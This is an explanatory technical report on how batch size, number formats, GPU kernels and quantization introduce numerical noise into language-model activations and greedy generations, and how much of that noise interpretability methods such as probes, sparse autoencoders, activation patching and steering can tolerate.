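# How much numerical noise activation patching, probing, sparse autoencoder and steering results tolerate

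## What the four methods measure and how computers round numbers

A large language model turns text into vectors of numbers called activations, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word) at each layer. Much of the research on how these models work draws conclusions from recorded activations. Researchers read or alter activations with four common methods: probing, sparse autoencoders, activation patching and steering. If a researcher sends the same text through the same model twice on a serving system, which is software that handles many users' requests at once, the second set of activations usually differs slightly from the first. A conclusion drawn from the first set might therefore not follow from the second.

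Anyone who uses a probe as a safety monitor has to deal with numerical noise. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, describes how teams usually train a probe once, on activations from one configuration, and then run it under whatever batch size and number format the serving system uses. Changing the batch size or number format alters the numbers without changing what they mean.

In this report, serving noise means the numerical differences that arise when the same model processes the same text and only the batch size, GPU routines, hardware or number format changes. Quantizing the model's weights to 8 or 4 bits, rewording the prompt and retraining the model are other, usually larger, kinds of change, and evidence about them cannot replace evidence about serving noise.

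### The forward pass and the four methods

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block adds an attention output, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. After the last block, one more matrix multiplication gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score called a logit, and a higher logit makes a token more probable as the next one. Most of this computation is matrix multiplication, so a typical number in an activation depends on sums of thousands of products. The symbol h stands for the residual-stream vector of one token at one layer.

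A **probe** is a small classifier whose input is h. The linear kind has a weight vector w and a constant b, which a researcher fits to labelled examples, and its verdict is the sign of a score:

verdict = sign(w·h + b)

A positive sign might stand for "this request is harmful" and a negative one for "harmless".

A **sparse autoencoder** describes h as a mixture of a few ingredients out of a long list. Its encoder multiplies h by a matrix, adds a constant vector and replaces every negative result with zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation of h from what remains:

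f = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc)  and  ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f usually has many more entries than h. Training penalises both errors in ĥ and active entries in f, so nearly all entries of f are zero for each token. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it. One latent might respond to legal language and little else. Some designs replace the zero cutoff with a learned threshold or keep only the k largest entries. In all these designs, a latent is either off or active with some strength.

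**Activation patching** tests what an activation causes. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, say "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", and then repeats the second run with one activation from the first in place of its own. The readout is often a logit difference, LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome), and the patching effect is the change in it:

effect = LD(with the patch) − LD(without the patch)

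If the difference moves from −2 to 0.5, the effect is 2.5. Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), recommend including such a measure because most effects add up linearly in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere. They also warn that the direction of patching changes what a result means. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted one shows whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching the other way shows whether the activation is necessary for it.

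**Steering** also intervenes, but with a vector that the researcher supplies:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers often compute the direction v by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts, such as rude replies, from the average on another, such as polite ones. α sets the strength. The researcher then judges what the model writes.

### Number formats and the order of addition

A computer stores a floating-point number as a sign, a power of two and a fraction with a fixed number of bits. Between 2^e and 2^(e+1), neighbouring values in a format with f stored fraction bits are 2^(e−f) apart, so the gap doubles at every power of two.

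| Format | Stored fraction bits | Gap between 1 and 2 | Gap between 16 and 32 | Gap between 256 and 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000019 | 0.00003 |
| fp16 | 10 | 1/1024 | 1/64 | 1/4 |
| bf16 | 7 | 1/128 | 0.125 | 2 |

A result that falls between two representable numbers is rounded to the nearer one, or to the one whose last bit is zero if it falls exactly halfway. The error is at most half the gap between them. That is about 0.4% of the number's value in bf16 and 0.05% in fp16, a factor of eight, as Wu and Xu (2026) note in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*. People still use bf16 because it has about the same range as fp32, while fp16 overflows above 65,504. Khatri had to discard every fp16 run of Google's Gemma 3 4B because its activations exceeded that limit.

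Floating-point addition is not associative: because each addition rounds, the way the additions are grouped can change the result. In bf16, for example, the next value above 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which is halfway between the two and rounds to 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258, which is exact.

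The order of addition can change the result even when the numbers are small. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders and get different results in bf16 but identical results in fp32. With 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, even the fp32 results differ in the last bits.

Matrix routines on GPUs lose less precision than these examples suggest. They usually multiply 16-bit inputs, keep the running total in fp32 and round to 16 bits at the end. With an fp32 total, 256 + 1 + 1 is 258 in any order. The documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (PyTorch, 2021) lists an exception. Some GPUs can round a few intermediate totals to 16 bits for speed, and PyTorch, the most common machine-learning library, allows this for bf16 by default.

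The final rounding to bf16 can still turn a tiny difference into a much larger one. Suppose two orders of the same long sum give 20.062498 and 20.062502 in fp32. The neighbouring bf16 values are 20 and 20.125, and their midpoint is 20.0625. The first total rounds to 20 and the second to 20.125, so a difference of 0.000004 becomes 0.125. Most totals are not close to a midpoint and round to the same value in either order. But a forward pass contains a very large number of sums, and each one that rounds differently changes the input to later layers. In Khatri's measurements, changing the batch size in bf16 typically moved the recorded activations by about 1% of their length.

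Order has the largest influence on the final bits. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructs the arithmetic of NVIDIA's closed matrix library bit for bit, also lists the precision of the partial sums, whether a multiplication and an addition share one rounding, and the point at which the routine rounds to its output format. For example, a textbook implementation of attention rounds its table of scores to bf16 halfway through the calculation, while a fused one keeps the intermediate values in fp32, so the two return different numbers from identical inputs.

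### Why the batch changes the order

A server may add the same numbers in a different order on a second run if its workload has changed. A GPU carries out each operation by running a kernel, a small program that spreads work over many cores. A kernel can keep a long sum on one core or divide it among several, and which is faster depends on how much other work there is.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, and two cores. When the row is alone, the kernel splits it to keep both cores busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When the batch holds four rows, the kernel can give each core whole rows, and it adds each row in order, as ((a + b) + c) + d. If the row is 256, 1, 1 and 1 and every addition is done in bf16, the total is 258 when the row is alone and 256 when it is in a batch of four. The exact answer is 259. Matrix multiplication,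 attention and normalisation all contain such sums, and common kernels for each split them differently at different batch sizes.

The order in which GPU threads finish affects a sum only if cores add their contributions to a shared total as each one finishes. This operation is called an "atomic add", and the forward pass of a language model normally contains none. Many engineers had a simpler explanation, that threads run concurrently and finish in an unpredictable order, which makes the order of additions unpredictable too. Yuan and colleagues similarly wrote that thread scheduling determines the order of a sum. In September 2025, Horace He quoted their passage in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* and argued that this account is incomplete. When he multiplied the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, all 1,000 results agreed to the last bit, despite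 extensive concurrency and rounding.

A second test did produce a difference. He multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied a batch of 2,048 rows by the same matrix and compared the same row of the result. The two answers differed by as much as 1,669, on sums of 4,096 products that were each up to a million in size. Each calculation gives the same result every time it is repeated, so the kernels are deterministic. Results vary because the batch size changes with the load on the server, which no single user can see or control.

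*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) later supported the correction, describing atomic adds as uncommon in current forward passes and batch-dependent sums as a central source of the variation. Wu and Xu reran 25 prompts on each of nine combinations of engine, number format, attention routine and batch size, and every combination reproduced its own logits exactly. A researcher who repeats a measurement at the same batch shape on the same machine may therefore miss the noise entirely.

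The property that these kernels lack is batch invariance. Zhao and colleagues define it formally. Let F_n be a kernel that processes a batch of n requests, with X and X′ two batches of sizes n and m. The kernel is batch-invariant if

x_i = x′_j  implies  F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j

for all batch sizes and positions. In words, a request gets the same result whatever company it keeps. Most kernels have only a weaker property, position invariance, which means that a request can move to another slot without any change in its result as long as the shape of the batch stays fixed.

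The shape rarely stays fixed on a busy server. The server first reads the whole prompt in one pass (prefill), then generates one token per step (decode). It admits new requests and drops finished ones between steps, so the batch around a request can change with every token generated.

Kernels that keep one order of addition at every batch size remove this source of noise, but they run more slowly. In He's test, 1,000 short generations took 26 seconds with the default kernels and 42 with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74% on larger models, and propose padding each decode batch to a constant size as a lower-overhead alternative. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that deterministic serving is still largely confined to debugging and verification, perhaps because of the slowdown. Even deterministic serving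 doesn't guarantee identical results across hardware or software versions. PyTorch, for example, doesn't guarantee identical bits between releases or platforms.

### Noise against margin

Whether a conclusion survives numerical noise depends on how large the noise is compared with the margin, the distance between a number and the point at which the decision drawn from it would change. If a probe's decision threshold is 0, a shift of 0.01 is harmless when the score is 3 but may reverse the decision when the score is 0.004.

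Wu and Xu prove a precise version for the choice of the next token. Let the margin γ be the top logit minus the second, and let ε_v be the amount by which noise shifts the logit of token v. The top token leads any rival u by at least γ, and noise changes that lead by ε_top − ε_u. The lead can shrink by at most the largest entry of ε minus the smallest, so the top token cannot change if this range is smaller than γ. Their measurements are consistent with this result. Across five fp16 and bf16 configurations, the top token differed from the fp32 choice only among the 39 of 500 prompts whose margin was below 0.25.

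Coarse formats can also erase the margin between two logits, because the gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers get larger, while the decision depends only on the difference between the logits. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) gives the example of logits −1025 and −1024, which imply probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. In bf16 both round to −1024, so the probabilities become equal. Such ties occur in practice. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), two language models classified people by income, and rounding their logits to bf16 put 132 and 177 records exactly on the decision threshold, compared with 10 and 26 when the same logits were rounded to fp16.

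The same noisy activations can therefore be accurate enough for one conclusion but not for another. In Khatri's experiments, changing the batch size in bf16 changed 0.14% of probe verdicts and 2.1% of the model's next-token choices, both computed from the same prompt activations. When a probe's classes are well separated, small errors rarely change its verdict, but a model chooses among about a hundred thousand tokens, and the top two often have nearly equal scores.

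Each of the four methods has its own margin. If noise adds a vector δ to h, a linear probe's score moves by w·δ, and its classification stays the same as long as |w·h + b| is larger than |w·δ|. For a sparse autoencoder, the margin is the distance between a latent's input and its switching point, so noise that would hardly change a strongly active latent can switch off a barely active one. For patching, it is the distance of the effect from zero, or from whatever cut-off the researcher uses to call a component important. Steering has the least direct margin, because the noise passes through the rest of the model, and often through many generated tokens, before it affects the judgement of whether the intervention worked.

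## How large serving noise is when the input text is fixed

The most direct measurements of this noise come from Khatri, who ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on film-review sentences, text messages and questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each model processed the texts at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16 in fp32, bf16 and fp16, except that Gemma's fp16 runs failed. All runs used the same software, random seed and order of texts. They also used PyTorch's deterministic mode, which does not make the kernels batch-invariant.

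For every text, Khatri recorded the residual stream at the last prompt token and at the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens, after block 3 and after the blocks at 50%, 75% and 100% of the model's depth. Only the recordings at the last prompt token completely isolate serving noise, because the two runs may generate different text after that. By the 20th generated token, changing the batch size in bf16 had caused about a quarter of the pairs of runs to generate different tokens. In those pairs, the difference between the activations has roughly the same norm as the activations themselves.

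Most runs used an NVIDIA L4, but the two larger models, Llama and Qwen, did not fit on it in fp32, so their fp32 runs used an A100. Comparing fp32 with bf16 or fp16 for these two models therefore changes the GPU as well as the format. All comparisons between batch sizes, and all comparisons for Gemma, keep the GPU fixed.

### Distances at the prompt

Khatri's main measure is the relative L2 distance, the length of the difference between two activations divided by the length of the first:

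d(h, h′) = ‖h − h′‖ / ‖h‖

If h = (3, 4) and h′ = (3.03, 4.04), the difference has length 0.05 and h has length 5, so the distance is 1%. The medians at the last prompt token were:

| What changed between the two runs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in bf16 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.49% |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.17% | 0.13% | no valid runs |
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005% |
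| Format, fp32 to bf16 | 1.0% (GPU also changed) | 0.85% (GPU also changed) | 0.44% |
| Format, fp32 to fp16 | 0.16% (GPU also changed) | 0.11% (GPU also changed) | no valid runs |

The noise on individual texts is fairly close to these medians. At block 3, changing the batch size in bf16 moved almost every activation by 0.1% to 3% and left only 24 (0.04%) unchanged.

The distances in bf16 are 7.8 times those in fp16 for Llama and 7.7 times for Qwen. Both ratios are close to eight, which is how much larger rounding errors are in bf16 because it has three fewer fraction bits (2³ = 8). The typical entry of a Llama or Qwen activation moved by three representable values in both formats. Changing the batch size thus causes ordinary rounding differences, whose size depends on how coarse the format is.

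Gemma is the only model for which the table separates the effect of batch size from the effect of number format. Two bf16 runs with batch sizes of 4 and 16 differ by 0.49%, slightly more than the 0.44% between bf16 and fp32 runs at the same batch size. For Gemma, then, changing the batch size is about as much of a concern as moving from fp32 to bf16. The difference between the two effects is small and comes from one model, and Khatri does not present it as a general property of bf16.

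### Random draws and fixed shifts

Khatri found that the distances between activations at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16 were close to equal in all 224 combinations of model, dataset, format, layer and token position tested. If a larger batch pushed activations steadily in one direction, the distance from 4 to 16 would instead equal the distance from 4 to 8 plus the distance from 8 to 16. Assuming equal distances gave a median error of 1.5% at the prompt, compared with 50% for the sum.

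Equal distances are consistent with each batch size adding its own, unrelated rounding error. Unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so if each error has length s, any two runs end up about √2·s apart.

Serving noise is random only to someone who cannot see the batch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that, for two common inference engines, vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library, anyone who knows the exact set-up can recompute an output bit for bit, even on a different NVIDIA GPU, by emulating the original in software. Averaging repeated runs therefore does not reduce the noise unless the batch size changes between them.

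A simple model separates what averaging removes from what it leaves behind:

h_run = h_exact + c + u_run

Here c is an error that every run in a given set-up shares, and u_run is an error that changes with the batch. If the u terms are unrelated, averaging n runs at different batch sizes reduces only the u part, giving an expected squared error of ‖c‖² + ‖u‖²/n.

A shared error cancels when one run is subtracted from another, so the equal distances between batch sizes do not show that c is zero. Gemma's figures give a rough estimate of c. If bf16 runs had only independent errors of 0.44% each, two of them would be √2 × 0.44% = 0.62% apart. The measured distance is only 0.49%, so the runs must share some error. Treating fp32 as exact gives ‖u‖² = 0.49²/2 = 0.12 and ‖c‖² = 0.44² − 0.12 = 0.07, in squared percentage points. Averaging bf16 runs over any number of batch sizes would still leave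 the result about 0.27% away from fp32. This calculation treats medians as if they were single distances, so it is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

A different format, GPU or attention kernel produces the same shift every time the researcher repeats the measurement, so averaging over runs does not reduce it. Averaging over texts can partly reduce rounding errors. If the rounding errors in different texts are unrelated, the mean activation of 500 texts contains much less noise than any single activation, even at one fixed batch size. This does not work for quantized weights, because quantization replaces a matrix W with W + E. That adds Ex to the output for every input x, and the average over many texts still contains E times the average input.

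### Why some systems show no prefill noise

*How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, a forum post from December 2025, appears to contradict Khatri. Its author ran inference in dozens of set-ups to see which changes left a detectable trace in the outputs or activations. Changing the batch size left no detectable trace during prefill but did during decode. Using a new attention algorithm, updating the CUDA library or splitting the model differently across GPUs also left detectable traces.

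The shapes of the matrices may reconcile the two. Khatri padded every prompt to 128 tokens, so a prefill pass multiplied matrices with 512 rows at batch size 4 and 2,048 rows at batch size 16. In decode, each request adds one row, so the same batches have 4 and 16 rows. Kernels split sums mainly to keep the whole GPU busy, so splitting is less useful with hundreds of rows than with 4 or 16.

Khatri's fp32 runs on the A100 follow this pattern. For prompt tokens, at least 99.9% of Llama's and Qwen's activations were identical to the last bit across batch sizes. For generated tokens, almost none were identical, but they differed by less than 0.001%. In the bf16 and fp16 runs on the L4, however, the kernels evidently changed their order of addition between 512 and 2,048 rows. The two groups of runs differ in both format and GPU, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

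*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) groups settings that give identical results, including batch sizes, into equivalence classes. Two batch sizes that give identical results on one system can give different results on another.

*God Does Not Play Dice* includes the source code of an attention kernel with such classes of batch size. The kernel uses the batch size to calculate how many pieces to split a sum into. For long contexts, it uses 17 pieces for a batch of 4, 9 for a batch of 8, 5 for a batch of 16, and 2 for every batch from 33 to 65. From 66 upwards, it doesn't split the sum. A researcher who compared only batches of 70 and 140 would therefore miss the variation between batches of 4 and 16. The study confirmed violations of batch invariance in 19 of 83 published kernels written by AI agents.

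"Prefill is invariant" and "a new batch size moves activations by 1%" each describe particular kernels at particular shapes, so neither is a general law. Khatri's batches of 4 to 16 are small compared with those on a busy server, and larger batches, or batches that mix prompts of different lengths, may run on other kernels.

### The direction of the noise

Serving noise tends to be larger in directions where a model's activations vary more from text to text. Khatri ranked the 50 directions of greatest variation by activation variance and separately by noise variance, and the two rankings had a median correlation of 0.88. Rounding explains this, because its error is proportional to the size of the number being rounded, so large components receive large errors. Many robustness tests instead add isotropic noise to activations, which consists of independent Gaussian values of equal size in every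 direction.

How noise is distributed across directions matters even when the total amount is the same. If an activation has 4,096 entries and isotropic noise equal to 1% of its length, each direction receives about 1%/√4096, or 0.016% of the activation's length. If the noise is instead distributed as the data are, a direction that carries 10% of the data's variance receives √0.1 × 1% = 0.32%, about twenty times as much. An isotropic test would badly understate the risk to a conclusion that depends on this direction, and would overstate it for directions along which the activations hardly vary.

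The Gaussian part of the assumption is also doubtful, at least for a single matrix multiplication. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, multiplied a random vector by a random matrix, once alone and once in a batch of 16, in 10,000 trials. If each output received independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the largest output would lose its place to the runner-up with probability

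P = Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

where Δ is the gap between the two and Φ is the normal distribution function. With the measured σ, this predicts a change in 1.36% of the bf16 trials and 0.17% of the fp16 trials. Yashwanth observed none.

Yashwanth's explanation is that the errors of different outputs are correlated. As evidence, the summed absolute covariances between different outputs, divided by the sum over all entries of the covariance matrix, came to 9% in bf16 and 47% in fp16. But taking absolute values makes the chance errors in about a million estimated covariances add up instead of cancelling. With 1,024 outputs and 10,000 trials, independent Gaussian noise would give a ratio of about 89%, so the measured values are not evidence of correlation. A simpler explanation is that rounding leaves most outputs of one multiplication exactly unchanged and moves a few by a whole step. A Gaussian with the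 same σ therefore adds small errors to many outputs that have none.

After a full forward pass, the typical entry has moved by three or four steps, so the noise is no longer sparse. It is still aligned with the data, and a researcher can preserve that alignment by recording activations on the same texts at two batch sizes and using the differences as test noise.

Because the noise aligns with the data, it can also rearrange activations locally while their overall layout stays nearly the same. Khatri's similarity index for the layouts, where 1 is a perfect match, never fell below 0.995 at the prompt. But the lists of each activation's ten nearest neighbours overlapped by only 95% between two bf16 runs, compared with 99% in fp16. Serving noise affects methods that cluster activations or classify them by their neighbours more than methods that draw one boundary through the whole set.

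### How later layers damp or amplify a difference

A rounding difference in an early layer passes through every later block, and each block adds rounding of its own. Khatri found that the relative distance grew by a median of 1% per block. At 10% per block, noise would grow more than twentyfold over 32 blocks. Activations in deeper blocks were typically 1.6 times as noisy as those after block 3, with a range of 1.1 to 6.4 times.

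The theory in Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, helps to explain why growth can be so slow. Tarawneh adds noise to every weight matrix and to every activation that enters a matrix multiplication:

x̃ = x + η · rms(x) · ξ

Here ξ is standard Gaussian noise, rms(x) is the typical size of the entries of x, and η sets the relative strength, so that η = 0.01 means noise of 1%. The amplification G is the change in the model's output per unit of η, for small η. Because the injected errors are independent, their effects add in squares:

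G² = q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + …

Each q is the sensitivity of the output to noise at one place. If every layer preserves the relative size of differences, all the q terms are similar and G² is proportional to the number of layers. The noise then grows only with the square root of depth, so a network with four times as many layers is twice as noisy.

Most current language models should do better than that, because they normalise the residual stream before each block reads it. Each block adds an output of roughly constant size, so after l blocks the stream's norm is about √l times that size. An error in the next block's output is therefore small relative to the stream and adds only about 1/l to G². The sum of these terms grows with the logarithm of depth.

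Training can reduce differences further. Across four sizes of GPT-2, an early family of OpenAI language models, Tarawneh found that G fell from 7.3 in the 12-layer model to 3.4 in the 48-layer one, while the noise level that halves next-token accuracy rose from 15% to 30%. The product of that noise level and G was close to 1 in all four models and averaged 1.45 across the thirteen smaller architectures that Tarawneh trained, so G predicts how much noise a network tolerates before its accuracy collapses. The deeper GPT-2 models are also wider, so depth may not be the only cause of the trend.

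A tolerance of 15% is nearly forty times the largest relative error of a single bf16 rounding, which explains why serving noise does not visibly damage a model's overall ability. But a conclusion about one probe score or one latent can fail at much lower noise than it takes to halve accuracy. Tarawneh's noise is also isotropic, so it has the drawbacks described above.

Noise affects some models more than it affects GPT-2. In Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers, 5% noise halved accuracy. Tarawneh also found that the model amplified 0.2% noise 1.9 times as much as 1% noise, so the effect is not proportional to the noise. For such a model, a test with large artificial noise is a poor guide to the effect of rounding.

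### Other GPUs, engines and 8-bit formats

Large models often run with tensor parallelism, which divides each matrix multiplication among several GPUs and adds their partial results. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the later version of their paper, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that the number of GPUs changes the order of these additions. Using more GPUs changes the result without making it more accurate.

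The broadest comparison of such set-ups, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), measures tokens instead of activations. It gives customers a way to check that a provider runs the model it advertises. The provider generates text with a known random seed. A verifier then runs the text through its own copy of the model and works out which token that copy would have chosen at each position. Because the verifier always reads the provider's text, the input stays fixed and an early difference cannot make the texts diverge. The score is the margin by which the token chosen by the verifier's copy beats the provider's token, and it is zero when the two match.

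The verifier in these tests ran vLLM in bf16 on one H200 GPU. The table gives the score that one token in a thousand exceeded. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, and the other two are dense models.

| How the provider's text was generated | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same set-up as the verifier | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Four H200s with tensor parallelism | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
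| One A100 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 4.02 |
| Four A100s with tensor parallelism | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Hugging Face instead of vLLM | 0.12 | 0.21 | 5.24 |
| Stored attention values in fp8 | 1.11 | 1.33 | 1.80 |
| Weights in fp8 | 1.03 | 1.24 | 1.58 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 2.69 | 3.11 | 3.07 |

For the two dense models, the GPU type, tensor parallelism and the choice of engine hardly change the score. The scores are not zero even when the set-ups match, probably because the provider generates one token at a time while the verifier reads the whole text in one prefill pass, with differently shaped matrices. Storing weights or attention values in 8-bit floating point (fp8) raises the score six- to ninefold, and 4-bit weights raise it about fifteen- to twentyfold. Quantization error is clearly larger than serving noise in these models, so a conclusion that holds under fp8 has probably passed a harsher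 test than ordinary serving. The scores rank the set-ups but cannot be converted into relative L2 distances, so they do not give the size of the noise inside the model.

### Expert switching

For the mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, moving from an H200 to a single A100, or from vLLM to Hugging Face, affected its rarest and largest disagreements more than 4-bit quantization did. With Hugging Face, only about 95% of tokens matched the verifier's, compared with 99.9% when both used the same set-up.

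The mixture-of-experts architecture gives a reason to expect large jumps in activations. It replaces the single feed-forward network in a block with many networks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. If the lowest-scoring selected expert is only 0.001 ahead of the next one, rounding can reverse their order. The token then passes through a different network, and its activation changes by an amount that depends on how much the two experts' outputs differ, however small the rounding difference was. In some designs, each expert can also process only a limited number of tokens, so other requests in the batch can push a token to another expert even without rounding.

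Expert switching may not be the whole explanation. Karvonen and colleagues did not count switches, and they leave open whether the architecture or details of the software cause the variation. Software seems to play a part, since in their results the score is 4.02 on one A100 and 0.75 on four, with the same model and router. Tolerance figures from dense models should not be applied to mixture-of-experts models until someone records the router's choices alongside the activations.

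### Overflow in fp16

Gemma-3-4B's activations exceed the range of fp16, so they overflow to infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity, or dividing one by the other, gives NaN ("not a number"), and nearly every calculation that includes a NaN also returns NaN. In Khatri's fp16 runs, all activations at the three deeper recording points and all logits were NaN, for every dataset and batch size. Other developers attribute the overflow to the way Gemma scales its token embeddings, combined with large weights after its normalisation steps.

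The activations after block 3 were still finite, which makes them the more dangerous part of the data. They look ordinary at generated tokens, but the model chose those tokens from NaN logits, so the activations describe meaningless text. A monitor can also miss NaNs. In standard floating-point arithmetic, NaN > 0 is false, so a probe that raises an alarm on positive scores would never raise one if every score were NaN. No tolerance threshold fixes these problems, so the software has to check that activations and logits are finite before anyone compares them.

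## How rounding changes the text a model generates

Serving noise stays near 1% only while both runs process the same text. During generation, each new token becomes input for the next step, so a rounding difference that changes one token also changes the input to every later step. The two runs are then processing different texts, and the size of the rounding error no longer limits how far apart their activations are.

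Rounding can change the generated text even under greedy decoding, in which the model outputs the token with the highest logit at every step. Many users expect greedy decoding to give the same answer every time because it involves no random choice.

### A near tie between two tokens

Suppose the two leading tokens, A and B, have logits of 20.08 and 20.03 before the last rounding step. The 0.05 margin makes A only slightly more probable than B (51% against 49% if all other tokens have negligible probability). bf16 rounds numbers just below 20.0625 to 20 and numbers just above it to 20.125. The table shows what can happen when the same request runs in three different batches.

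| Run | A before rounding | B before rounding | A in bf16 | B in bf16 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.08 | 20.03 | 20.125 | 20 | A |
| 2 | 20.05 | 20.07 | 20 | 20.125 | B |
| 3 | 20.06 | 20.02 | 20 | 20 | the one listed first |

In run 2, noise from earlier layers lowers A by 0.03 and raises B by 0.04. Together these changes exceed A's original lead, so B wins. In run 3, A is still ahead before rounding, but both logits round to 20. Gond and colleagues note that the serving engine SGLang breaks such ties by choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary, so B wins if it comes before A, despite its lower score before rounding.

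Yuan and colleagues recorded two bf16 runs that diverged at a choice between "know" and "have". The probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" in one run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in the other. The difference between two words' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the first run, this difference is ln(49.75/43.91) = 0.125, which is one bf16 step for logits between 16 and 32. In the second run, it is zero, to within the precision of the printed percentages. A shift of one rounding step therefore turned a lead of six percentage points into a tie, and the model continued with "have" instead of "know".

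### How often the texts part

Khatri had each model generate 20 tokens greedily from every text and compared the tokens between runs:

| What changed between the two runs | Different first token | Different token 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in bf16 | 2.1% | 25% |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0 | 0 |
| Format, fp32 to bf16 (GPU also changed for Llama and Qwen) | 2.6% | 32% |
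| Format, fp32 to fp16 (GPU also changed) | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The fp32 result covers 5,610 comparisons for each of the three models. In bf16, the share at token 20 was 21% for Llama, 27% for Gemma and 28% for Qwen.

If very small margins are about equally common at every size, the number of flips should be proportional to the noise, and bf16 should cause about eight times as many as fp16. At token 20 the ratio was 5.6 for Llama and 7.7 for Qwen, roughly as predicted.

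Khatri had saved the output logits at the same four positions as the activations, but not the generated tokens. Because decoding was greedy, the model chose the token with the highest logit at each position, so Khatri could recover these tokens without running the models again.

The method cannot recover the tokens between the four positions it compares, so the first recorded disagreement may come several tokens after the real one. Two texts can also diverge at token 12 but both have "the" at token 20, and the comparison then counts them as identical. The bf16 runs differed at token 20 in 25.1% of comparisons and at one or more of the four positions in 25.8%, so the texts diverged in at least 25.8% of comparisons.

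Researchers who saved only activations can still detect most of these cases, because the activation after block 3 depends mainly on the current token. At token 20, the relative distances between bf16 runs cluster near 0.3% (rounding) and near 100% (different tokens), with only 1.5% of them in between. With a cut-off of 10%, the share of texts classed as diverged differed from the share found using the recovered tokens by about one percentage point on average. Like the logits, this test detects only a different current token, so it can miss cases where only earlier tokens differ.

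Once the generated texts diverge, even the overall layout of the activations changes. When the batch size changed in bf16, Khatri's similarity index was nearly perfect at the prompt but had a median of 0.64 at token 20. Most of the changes in probe classifications at generated tokens are also due to the difference in text.

In other experiments, the texts stayed identical for longer. Gond and colleagues ran 350 chat requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first one at a time and then under a changing load. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched immediately after it. Thinking Machines Lab asked a much larger Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, all with the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Khatri's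 texts may have diverged sooner because the models received raw sentences without a chat format, which leaves many continuations about equally plausible.

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, give a rate per step. When they changed the batch around a request, Llama-3.1-8B chose a different token at 0.48% of steps on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Across five models and three benchmarks the rate was between 0.3% and 1.3%. If every step has the same chance p of a flip, the share of texts that have parted after n tokens is

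share parted = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.48%, this gives 9% after 20 tokens, 38% after 100 and 99% after 1,000. The formula is only a rough guide, because near ties are spread unevenly through real texts. Still, a flip rate that looks negligible per token matters for long outputs.

### Why long reasoning makes it worse

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Yuan and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with two ordinary chat models of similar size on five mathematics and programming benchmarks. They ran each model with greedy decoding on L40S and A100 GPUs, using two or four GPUs and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They tested all 12 of these configurations in bf16, fp16 and fp32.

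The study's best-known result is that, in bf16, the Qwen-based reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and its output length by up to 9,000 tokens on AIME 2024 competition problems. Both figures are standard deviations across the 12 configurations. They were 5.7% and about 6,000 tokens in fp16, and zero in fp32. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the chat models, they were 1.7% and 211 tokens in bf16.

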